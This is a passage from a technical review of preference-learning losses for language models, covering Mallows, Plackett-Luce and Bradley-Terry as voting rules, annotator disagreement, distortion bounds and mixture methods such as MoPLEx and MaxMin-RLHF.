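| Plackett-Luce | 56.5% | 51.3% | 68.9% | 48.6% |

Mallows beats Plackett-Luce on all four models, and both new losses beat Mallows. The published table has no error bars, but with 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 1.8 points. Mallows therefore has a clear lead over Plackett-Luce on Gemma 2B and Llama 3B but not on the other two. On Llama 8B, hardly any method improved on the untrained model. The judge was instructed not to favour an answer merely for being longer, but the win rates are not corrected for length.

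Results are less consistent for how well the trained models reproduce the reward model's ranking. On Qwen 1.5B, the rank correlation was 0.039 for Mallows and 0.047 for Plackett-Luce, a difference within the variation between five training runs. On Qwen 7B, Mallows scored higher, with 0.467 against 0.453 for Plackett-Luce. The new losses did better than both, scoring 0.129 to 0.154 on the smaller model and 0.483 to 0.486 on the larger. This test ranks responses by their average log-probability per token under the trained policy, whereas the Mallows and Plackett-Luce losses order them by implicit reward, so a model could fit its training data well and still do badly on the test.

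Base models are also an unusual starting point. When asked for the smallest breed of dog, the untrained Qwen 1.5B replied with an unrelated question, and the versions trained with Mallows and Plackett-Luce repeated a meaningless token until they reached the length limit. The models trained with the two new losses both answered "Chihuahua". Win rates here therefore depend partly on whether a model has learned to answer at all.

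The difference may arise because the new losses directly reward raising the probability of a good answer, while the Mallows and Plackett-Luce losses depend only on gaps between responses. Rewarding this directly would help a base model most, so the ordering in the table might not hold for models that already follow instructions. Haldar and colleagues also used β = 0.1 for every loss, although β has a different role in the Mallows loss.

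### Labels from a single scorer

Every experiment here on Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen takes its labels from one reward model, so the labels contain no disagreement. If the Mallows model is taken literally, the correct φ is 0 for every prompt, whether it asks for a capital city or for advice on overcoming a fear. Any improvement from the dispersion factor therefore cannot come from matching the dispersion of the labels. The factor might instead help because it varies β usefully, or because next-token entropy is related to the reward model's reliability. Shuffling the factor between prompts would test the first possibility, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report doing this.

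The Pythia results use human labels and come closest to testing the original idea, but each pair has only one label.

The use of AI judges also limits the conclusions, because a judge returns one verdict per comparison, as if each question had a single better answer. A model would gain nothing on AlpacaEval from keeping a minority's preferred style of answer available, even if that were the main benefit of modelling dispersion.

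These studies are also small, with no model above 9 billion parameters. Haldar and colleagues independently tested Tang and Feng's loss, and their results support Tang and Feng's finding that Mallows does better than Plackett-Luce, but they did not test the contribution of φ. Chen and colleagues name Llama 3 and Zephyr as models that developers fine-tuned with DPO, but they give no example of a Mallows loss being used outside research.

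## Whose ranking does the model learn when annotators disagree?

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Every annotator is sure of their ranking and would give it again. A majority prefers A to both B and C, and everyone prefers B to C. Any method that turns these rankings into a single order acts as a voting rule. From these rankings, Bradley-Terry puts B first and the Kendall version of the Mallows model puts A first.

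### Bradley-Terry and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley-Terry ranks responses by their average win rate when every pair is equally likely to be compared. Voting theorists call this average the Borda count.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
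| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, so each response's total predicted wins equal its total actual wins. For A, the model predicts win rates of 42% against B and 78% against C, which add up to 120%, as do the true rates of 60% and 60%. A response's predicted total rises with its score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

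The model therefore predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy under DPO would output B about 95% of the time and A about 5%. The comparisons with C cause this reversal, even though no annotator ranks C first. If annotators compared only A and B, the model would favour A.

Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another. If each person's satisfaction falls in equal steps, from 1 to 0.5 to 0, average satisfaction is 0.7 with B and 0.6 with A, the same as their win rates. If the majority's satisfaction with B is only 0.1, the average for B falls to 0.46, while A's stays at 0.6. The rankings are identical in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average satisfaction from comparisons like these, even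 with unlimited data.

They illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, which helps students from poorer families. Leaving the grant out saves the majority a small inconvenience and may keep some of the minority out of college, but labels from both groups count equally.

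Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the majority in the example falsely reports that C is better than B, B's average win rate falls from 70% to 40% and A wins.

The camps can also come from different instructions rather than different groups of people. Anthropic HH combines comparisons in which annotators chose the more helpful response with others in which they chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer to a safe one in 52.4% of cases, and the one trained on harmlessness did so in 3.7%. The model trained on both did so in 25.1%, a compromise that annotators were not told to make in either part.

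### The Kendall version and the Kemeny ranking

For N rankings at a total distance D from the central ranking, the Mallows likelihood is φ^D / Z^N. Z is the same for every central ranking, and φ is less than 1, so the central ranking with the smallest total distance has the highest likelihood. As *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) points out, maximising the likelihood under the Kendall distance is therefore the same as finding the Kemeny ranking, which reverses the fewest of the annotators' pairwise preferences.

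| Central ranking | Pairs reversed, majority | Pairs reversed, minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The other three rankings average at least 1.8, so A, B, C is the best fit at every φ between 0 and 1. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (Peters, 2026) describes an equivalent way of scoring a ranking, in which each majority preference the ranking contradicts adds a penalty proportional to the size of that majority's lead. When the majority preferences form a consistent order, as they do here, that order contradicts none of them and is the Kemeny ranking. When they don't, finding the Kemeny ranking can be extremely hard. Peters proves that the problem is NP-hard even with three voters. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof, which settled a question that had been open for 25 years.

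The Mallows model with Spearman distance puts a different item first. Crispino, Mollica and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and accurate inference for mixtures of Mallows models with Spearman distance*, stress a long-neglected result that this model's best central ranking orders items by their average position. The average positions are 1.6 for B, 1.8 for A and 2.6 for C, so the consensus is again the Borda order, B, A, C, which nobody gave as their ranking.

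The language-model losses differ in the same way. The Spearman loss puts B first whatever the value of φ, because its multiplier changes the size of the gaps but not their order. Tang and Feng's smoothed count of order violations, which favours the majority on any single pair, is lowest when A comes first. But its first update pushes B up twice as hard as A, because B's margin of wins over losses is twice A's. If gradient descent acts directly on the implicit rewards, A overtakes B only once both rewards are about 2.7 above C's. At β = 0.1, that is a log-ratio gap of 27, so a run that stopped earlier would end with B first.

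### Noise or two camps?

An average of 0.8 reversed pairs gives φ ≈ 0.43 in the Kendall version of the Mallows model. The table compares the actual rankings with the best fit of each of three models. Plackett-Luce is fitted to whole rankings.

| Ranking | Annotators | Mallows, Kendall | Mallows, Spearman | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 43% | 22% | 25% |
| B, C, A | 40% | 8% | 22% | 16% |
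| B, A, C | 0% | 19% | 39% | 37% |
| A, C, B | 0% | 19% | 7% | 7% |
| C, A, B | 0% | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| C, B, A | 0% | 3% | 7% | 9% |

All three models give about half the probability or more to rankings that nobody holds. The Kendall version's most probable ranking is the majority's, but it gives the minority's ranking a probability of 8%, although 40% of people hold it. It also implies that 30% of people prefer C to B, when nobody does.

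This happens because the estimate of φ depends only on the average distance from the central ranking, which Crispino and colleagues also show for the Spearman version. Suppose everyone in a second population prefers A, B, C but makes reporting errors that follow the Mallows model and reverse 0.8 pairs on average. The fit is again A, B, C with φ ≈ 0.43. A model that gives A would please everyone in this second population, including those who reported B, C, A by mistake, but would give 40% of the original population the response they like least.

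A developer with full rankings could distinguish mistakes from disagreement between camps by checking how often each ranking occurs, as well as φ. If mistakes explained the data, B, A, C would be more than twice as common as B, C, A, because it reverses one pair from the central ranking A, B, C instead of two. In the example, 40% of annotators give B, C, A and none give B, A, C. A mixture with a separate central ranking for each camp could represent this.

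Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction between two views of the data in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Maximum likelihood has a clear justification if people are making noisy estimates of one correct ranking, but much less if they have different values, because then there is no correct ranking to estimate.

The difference matters most when annotators split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A. The best-fitting φ is then 1, the same as when every annotator is indifferent. Chen and colleagues interpret a φ near 1 as meaning that any answer is equally reasonable. That describes the indifferent annotators well, but in the split group everyone thinks one answer is the best and another the worst.

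If developers estimated φ from these labels, both kinds of Mallows loss would give the prompt no weight, since c(x) and −log φ(x) are both zero. DPO's target gap would also be zero for every pair. The policy would then keep the preference it had before training, except where training on other prompts changed it. If the reference policy usually gives A, the indifferent population is no worse off, but half of the divided population keeps getting its least favourite answer.

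### When majorities form a cycle

With three camps, there may be no ranking that agrees with every majority. Suppose a third of people rank the responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Bradley-Terry gives all three responses the same score, which would also be correct if everybody were indifferent. In the Kendall version of Mallows, the three camps' rankings fit equally well as the centre, each with φ ≈ 0.83. If the camps have sizes of 40%, 35% and 25% instead, both models break the tie, but differently. The majorities are now 65% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 60% for C over A. The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, which goes against only the smallest majority, the 60% who prefer C to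 A. Bradley-Terry puts B first because the average win rates are 55% for B, 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, a reward model can rank every pair of responses as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. This applies to any model that gives each response one score, not just to Bradley-Terry. A Mallows central ranking has the same limit because it is also a single order.

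Liu and colleagues drew the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. If at least three labelers each choose a ranking of n responses uniformly at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants, so a cycle becomes almost certain as n grows.

Uniformly random rankings describe human preferences poorly, and Liu and colleagues extend the result to labelers who build rankings by the step-by-step rule of Plackett-Luce. Each response has a positive weight between fixed limits, and the constants now depend on those limits and on the number of labelers. The result is less damaging to reward models than it sounds, because under that rule the response with the larger weight is always more likely to win a pair, so the underlying population has no cycles and a reward model can represent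 it perfectly. The cycles come from asking a fixed number of people about a very large number of responses.

The theorem is therefore about small panels and does not show that the public has cyclic preferences about most prompts. Different camps can produce real cycles, as in the example, and Liu and colleagues cite evidence of them outside language models. But a cycle needs at least three responses, so it cannot appear in an ordinary preference dataset with two responses per prompt.

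### Two tests for a voting rule

Ge and colleagues judge reward learning by axioms, which are properties that a good voting rule should have. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the first gets the higher reward. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule returns that ranking. In the running example, that ranking is A, B, C, which the Kendall version of Mallows returns but Bradley-Terry doesn't.

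When each response can have any score, Bradley-Terry at least satisfies Pareto optimality, as it does by putting B above C. Ge and colleagues prove that it can violate Pareto optimality when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, and that so can every convex loss that penalises misordered pairs in the usual way. The theorem covers the Spearman loss but not the smoothed count of order violations, which is not convex.

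For example, suppose the reward depends on two features, length and accuracy. Most annotators value both equally, while the rest only want short answers. Write each response as a pair of numbers, with length first. The annotators compare (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which the majority ranks in that order and the minority in reverse. The best fit spaces the three scores evenly. A weighted sum of the features can do that only if it gives accuracy no weight, since length falls in equal steps from 2 to 1 to 0 and accuracy does not. The fitted reward therefore favours length alone.

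Suppose we add a response that is slightly shorter than (0, 0) and more accurate by twice as much. Both groups prefer it to (0, 0), the majority because the accuracy outweighs the lost length and the minority because it is shorter. The reward model still scores it lower than (0, 0). Ge and colleagues' full example uses near-copies of all three responses so that adding them barely changes the fit.

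Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) find in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that making the reward model more flexible isn't enough to guarantee Pareto optimality, which can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width. Their explanation is that conflicting labels penalise large rewards, so the model uses its limited range to fit the comparisons that are most common or involve the largest differences, and can get a small but unanimous preference wrong.

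This explanation suggests changing the data instead of the model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove, under further assumptions, that linear rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the differences between responses are all the same size. Majority consistency can still fail. Another approach is to change the fitting procedure. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm for linear rewards that violates both axioms less often than Bradley-Terry.

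These theorems prove that failures can occur but don't establish how common they are. The counterexamples rely on very precise placement of responses, and a language model can change its features during training. Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that unanimity is rare among large groups of annotators. They consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and one response is better on all of them.

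### What comparisons cannot reveal

Axioms do not account for the strength of people's preferences. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss of satisfaction directly. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and assume that the user prefers a response with utility u to one with utility v with probability σ(κ(u − v)). A larger κ means choices follow utilities more reliably. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best policy's average utility to that of the policy the method learns. A distortion of 2 means the trained model could give users half the available satisfaction.

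Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose κ = 5 and 20% of users have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The other 80% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority nearly always chooses A. The majority prefers the alternatives only weakly, so it still picks A 38% of the time. Overall, A wins half of its comparisons, and comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. A's average utility is 0.20 and the others' is 0.08, but this difference can't be recovered from the labels. The estimate of φ from these labels would be 1, which is supposed to mean that every answer is equally reasonable.

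Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user and many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(κ/2) × (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

This limit applies to every pairwise loss, including those based on the Mallows model. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy whose responses no other permitted policy can beat more than half the time, reaches the limit. For RLHF and DPO without a KL constraint, the guarantee is the square of the same expression.

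| κ | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Nash learning (lowest possible) | RLHF and DPO, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

With a KL constraint, the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same, but the worst-case distortion for RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with κ. This can happen when most comparisons involve a response that the reference policy almost never produces. The scores then mainly reflect how other responses compare with that one, and can be badly wrong about the responses the policy can realistically produce. Depending on how developers choose the pairs, the distortion can even be unbounded.

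These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues construct populations to produce them. The numbers don't measure how much satisfaction users of existing chatbots lose. They also depend on the assumption that utilities can be compared between people, so that one person's strong preference can outweigh several weak ones.

### Does one model have to compromise?

Defenders of the usual methods can reply that a single model has to settle on one ranking. In the running example, if the model gives A, 60% of people get their first choice and 40% get their last. If it gives B, 40% get their first choice and everyone else gets their second. A reasonable person could choose either. A better voting rule cannot remove the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, order any two options without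 regard to how voters rank the others, and avoid giving one voter all the power.

The Borda count has merit as a compromise because it favours responses that most people find acceptable and limits the influence of extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise it for overlooking the students who need grants, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

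This defence justifies a compromise, but not letting a loss function determine which one. A developer who replaces the Spearman loss with the exact Kemeny rule changes the winner from B to A, which is a decision about whose preferences count. But changing φ in the Spearman loss never changes the winner on a prompt whose responses have all been compared equally often.

The defence also assumes that everyone must get the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two equally common types of user, each of whom values only one of two responses. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average utility of 0.5, while one that gives each type the response it values has an average of 1. Their method learns from one comparison per user and adapts its policy to groups that developers specify in advance,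 which may overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on simulated comparisons. In the worst-served group, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy.

The advantage depends on knowing something relevant about the user. A chatbot that could tell which camp a user belonged to could give A to the 60% and B to the 40%, and everyone would get their first choice. Without that information, someone still has to choose between A and B. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when group membership is unrelated to preferences, their method cannot improve on the worst-case limit for a single policy.

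## Can training preserve disagreement instead of averaging it?

A developer who can't tell which camp a user belongs to can still avoid training a model to give one compromise answer. Training can take into account how evenly people split on each pair, aim for a policy that gives each answer as often as people prefer it, fit a separate model to each camp, or teach the policy to offer several answers. Most of these methods need more than the one anonymous label per pair that an ordinary preference dataset contains.

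### Vote shares as labels

If 60 of 100 annotators prefer one response, a soft label records 0.6 instead of a win. Conservative DPO puts this share, p, into the loss:

loss = −p × log σ(βΔ) − (1 − p) × log σ(−βΔ)

This is the average DPO loss over the individual votes, so its minimum is also at a predicted preference of p. Soft labels therefore add nothing if a developer already trains on every vote, and help only if the developer would otherwise train on the majority verdict.

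*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposes another loss. It replaces the probability of the preferred response with the weighted average π(y₁|x)^p × π(y₂|x)^(1−p), swaps the exponents for the rejected response, and treats the reference policy in the same way. After taking logarithms, what remains is

loss = −log σ((2p − 1) × βΔ)

The factor 2p − 1 appears in the same place as c(x) in the Spearman loss, but it comes from votes on the pair instead of next-token entropy. It is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for a 60 to 40 split and 0 for a tie. The first update is the same as in conservative DPO, with a weight of β × (p − 0.5). For a 60% majority, conservative DPO then stops updating at βΔ ≈ 0.41, while the geometric loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the minority votes slow the updates without stopping them.

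In the experiments, the soft labels were the probabilities with which PaLM 2-L, a Google language model, named each response as better. The same model judged the trained policies' answers against GPT-4's. The table gives win rates for PaLM 2-XS, a smaller model.

| Test prompts | Before preference training | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday plans | 24.5% | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
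| Anthropic HH, helpfulness | 5.7% | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Anthropic HH, harmlessness | 31.5% | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |

On the planning data, conservative DPO was the best of the three methods at predicting preference labels, yet models trained with it wrote much worse plans. The paper attributes this to the models always choosing their most probable next token, which meant that reproducing a split in preferences accurately brought no benefit. Because the labels reflect one model's uncertainty and the test rewards a single best answer, we cannot tell from these experiments whether a minority's preference survives training. Testing that would require several human votes per pair, but not the annotators' identities.

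### Matching the policy to the split

A loss can fit the vote share exactly and still produce a lopsided policy. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that for two responses, the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives each one a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × p^(1/β)

where p is the share of people who prefer that response. At β = 0.1 and with equal starting probabilities, a 60% majority gets its response 98.3% of the time.

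*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case preference collapse. A KL penalty with β = 1 would give the right exponent, but the reference policy would still distort the result. Suppose 70% of people prefer a response that the reference policy makes 99 times less likely than the alternative. The trained policy would choose that response only about 2% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses, the reference policy was often this lopsided, possibly because the responses differed in length.

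They therefore look for a penalty R(π) that makes the best policy equal to the Plackett-Luce choice probabilities, exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′)). The objective is the average of r(x, y) + R(π(y|x)). Setting its derivative to zero for every response and inserting the desired policy gives a differential equation:

π R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

Its solutions are R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π, and the two constants don't affect which policy is best. Because the average of −log π is the policy's entropy, the solution is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference policy.

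Slocum and colleagues attribute collapse to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward. The second explanation seems more fundamental. Xiao and colleagues note that without any penalty, the model would always give the majority's answer, even if the majority were only 51%. The KL penalty reduces this collapse but is too weak to prevent it at the usual values of β.

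When OPT-1.3B was trained without the reference policy, its text was much less predictable, with a perplexity of about 2,340 compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Nearly all possible texts are nonsense that a reward model was never trained to score. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the plain entropy bonus only for text to which the reference policy assigns enough probability, and the KL penalty elsewhere.

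The revised method reduced the divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's predicted preference. At β = 1, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. At β = 0.1, the reduction for Llama-2-7B was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33. In the β = 1 comparison, Llama's average answer also grew from 108 to 254 tokens. The −log π bonus may be responsible, since it increases with every uncertain token.

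The main objection is that the method matches the policy to a reward model rather than to people's preferences. In the 60/40 example, a policy that matched the Bradley-Terry scores perfectly would give A 38% of the time, B 51% and C 11%, although everyone prefers B to C. Training needs only ordinary pairwise labels, but the result reflects the population only if the reward model has learned how people's preferences are actually split.

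Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into the policy's entropy and its cross-entropy with the reference policy. They give the entropy its own weight, α, and keep β for the cross-entropy. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y|x)^(β/α) × p^(1/α). The table shows the effect at β = 0.1.

| α | Share for an 80% majority, equal starting probabilities | What remains of a 99 to 1 starting advantage |
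|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (DPO) | 99.9999% | 99 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.6 to 1 |

In one experiment, Mistral-7B models trained on Anthropic HH wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. In the examples given, the DPO model called the doctor Amelia both times. With α set to twice β, the names and plots varied. Raising DPO's sampling temperature to 1.4 also added variety, but one story broke down into fragments of code.

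Quality fell when α was large, and a value between β and 1 worked best. Slocum and colleagues suggest that label noise is one reason. If a fifth of the labels are mistakes, a policy that matches them will make the same mistakes a fifth of the time.

Matching also doesn't ensure that users get the answer they want. If 60% of users want A and 40% want B, a policy that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of requests. Always giving A would satisfy 60%. Matching is therefore better suited to representing a range of views or producing creative variety than to pleasing individual users.

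### Separate groups and the limits of pairs

A mixture model assumes that the population contains k groups, each with its own scores. If group c makes up a share α_c of the population, the probability of a ranking is

P(ranking) = Σ_c α_c × P_c(ranking)

where P_c is the Plackett-Luce probability under that group's scores. (This α_c has nothing to do with the entropy weight α.) Annotators don't have to say which group they belong to, but the data must contain enough information to separate the groups, and pairs often don't.

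*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Half the population ranks them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. Another population could instead be split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. In both populations, people divide equally over A and B and over C and D, and agree on every other pair. Any ranking of three responses is also equally common in both. Only rankings of all four show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D.

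Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer items, so different mixtures can produce exactly the same data. Their proof uses groups that score all items equally except one, and differ only in their score for that one. The probability of a ranking then depends only on that item's position, and there are at most 2k − 1 positions. 2k such groups outnumber the positions, so some weighted sum of their distributions cancels to zero. For suitable scores, k of the weights are positive and k are negative, and moving the negative terms to the other side gives two different mixtures of k groups with identical predictions.

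Identifying two groups therefore requires rankings of at least four items, and the paper proves that four are enough. For more than two groups, it proves a weaker result. With eight items, for example, up to six groups are identifiable except for a negligible set of score values. As a warning, the paper cites an earlier analysis that found four voting blocs in Irish ballots with five candidates, where a different set of blocs might have explained the same ballots equally well.

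Adding responses to the dataset does not solve the problem if annotators see only two at a time. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows that pairs alone cannot identify even two groups when each comparison is an independent draw from the population. Rankings of any four responses are enough to identify two groups, as are the top three from a longer list.

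Training can also preserve disagreement by using annotator identities, which link each person's answers across pairs. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses 971 comparisons from 60 simulated raters, or about 16 each, to find groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. The simulated raters follow their group's preference 80% to 85% of the time, so they are easier to group than real annotators, whose tastes may not form clear groups.

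### How MoPLEx fits a mixture

MoPLEx trains one adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each group on top of a shared language model. Each group's scores are the implicit rewards of its own policy. The method alternates between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. For every ranking, calculate the probability that it came from each group. If two groups are equally large and give a ranking probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, it belongs to the first with probability 0.75.
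2. Set each group's size to the average of these probabilities, and train its adapter on all the rankings, weighted by the same probabilities.

Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by having the base model write additional responses, which they place in no particular order below the annotated ones. They prove that the mixture is identifiable with at least k additional responses, provided these have distinct scores. However, the proof applies to data in which the generated responses can also take the top places, and the method never produces such data. Because it builds the long rankings from the short ones without further annotation, two sets of annotator groups that produce the same short rankings will also produce the same long ones. The added responses therefore provide no new information about the annotators.

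Scoring m responses for k groups takes k × m passes through the model. To reduce this, MoPLEx scores only a few responses exactly, called anchors, and estimates the others from the slope of the score at each anchor:

r(y) ≈ r(y₀) + gradient at y₀ · (h(y) − h(y₀))

Here y₀ is an anchor and h is the numerical representation of a text at the model's input. The method averages the estimates from all the anchors. Li and colleagues report squared relative errors below 5% on models with up to 34 billion parameters. A squared error of 4% corresponds to a typical error of about 20% in the score. The approximation still seems good enough in practice, since using exact scores raised ranking accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.6%.

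The MoPLEx experiments used Qwen-3-0.6B and two datasets. In UltraFeedback, the four groups are rating criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, and the same four responses are ranked on each criterion. Persona contains pairwise comparisons from 12 demographic profiles. Group accuracy is how often a method assigns a ranking to the right group, and ranking accuracy is how often it correctly predicts which of two responses ranks higher.

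| Method | Group accuracy, UltraFeedback | Ranking accuracy, UltraFeedback | Group accuracy, Persona | Ranking accuracy, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one model | – | 58.2% | – | 57.7% |
| MiCRo, mixture on pairs | 26.6% | 57.7% | 19.6% | 53.2% |
| EM-DPO, mixture on pairs | 26.9% | 59.3% | 18.3% | 49.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF, mixture on pairs | 27.2% | 60.6% | 18.4% | 49.8% |
| MoPLEx | 70.9% | 75.0% | 57.1% | 76.4% |

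On UltraFeedback, the older mixtures identified the right group barely more often than the 25% expected from guessing. But their reliance on pairs cannot explain most of MoPLEx's lead in ranking accuracy, because MoPLEx still reached 71.6% when Li and colleagues split the rankings into pairs and changed nothing else. It reached 70.7% without the generated responses and 65.5% with one group instead of four, so modelling the groups separately contributed the most.

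The Persona result needs a different explanation, because MoPLEx must also have used clues about the group in the prompts or responses to reach 57.1%. If 12 groups are equally common, knowing only which of two responses someone preferred can identify the group at most 2 times in 12, or 17%. Those clues may be useful in a product, but the result isn't evidence that preferences alone reveal the groups. Li and colleagues warn that their method might learn spurious links between preferences and demographics.

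### A dispersion parameter for each group

Li and colleagues also describe a mixture of Mallows models, in which each group has its own central ranking and its own dispersion φ_c(x). This would separate how much the groups differ from how much rankings vary within each group, which a single φ combines. In the 60/40 example, two groups with φ close to 0 reproduce the rankings almost exactly.

Their formula uses the reverse-major-index distance and keeps the normaliser that Tang and Feng drop. A mixture needs the normaliser because, without it, the group with the larger φ would appear to fit every ranking better at the same distance. Each group's dispersion would have to be estimated from the rankings themselves, since the entropy proxy gives every group the same φ for a given prompt and pair of responses.

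The statistical theory is further along than the language-model experiments. Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2014 how to learn a mixture of two Mallows models, and Allen Liu and Ankur Moitra extended this to any fixed number of models in 2018. Li and colleagues compare only the Plackett-Luce version of their method with other methods.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Once there is a reward model for each group, a developer who wants a single policy still has to combine them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, maximises the average reward of whichever group is worst off:

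maximise: min over groups c of (average of r_c(x, y)) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Suppose again that satisfaction in the 60/40 example falls in equal steps from 1 to 0, and ignore the KL penalty. Always giving B produces the highest average satisfaction but leaves the majority at 0.5. The policy that maximises the satisfaction of the worst-off group gives A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which leaves both groups at 0.67.

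Group size does not affect this calculation. The answer would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population, even though always giving A would then fully satisfy the other 99%. A small cluster of careless annotators could have the same influence. The objective also requires rewards to be comparable between groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's scores leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but can change which group counts as worst off.

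The protection also depends on finding the right groups. In Li and colleagues' tests, the mixture from MaxMin-RLHF predicted rankings by helpfulness with 73.0% accuracy but rankings by truthfulness with only 48.6%, no better than chance. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* avoids this difficulty by taking the groups as known, which requires a group label for every comparison. It applies a worst-group objective directly to the policy, without a reward model. Brodkey and colleagues' more recent group-adaptive method also requires the groups to be specified in advance.

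### Several answers to choose from

Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, let the model write k responses and the user pick one. They prove that some policy, sampled k times independently, achieves a win rate of at least k/(k + 1) against any policy that gives a single response. A win means a randomly chosen user likes at least one of the k responses as much as the rival's. The guarantee is 50% for one response, 67% for two, 75% for three and 90% for nine.

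The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player submits one response and wins if the user prefers it to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy, so each player wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can do better by switching policies, so any other policy wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time against k samples from the equilibrium policy.

No method can guarantee more in general, because if every ranking of a very large number of responses is equally common, a new response compared with k others has a chance of almost exactly 1/(k + 1) of being a user's favourite.

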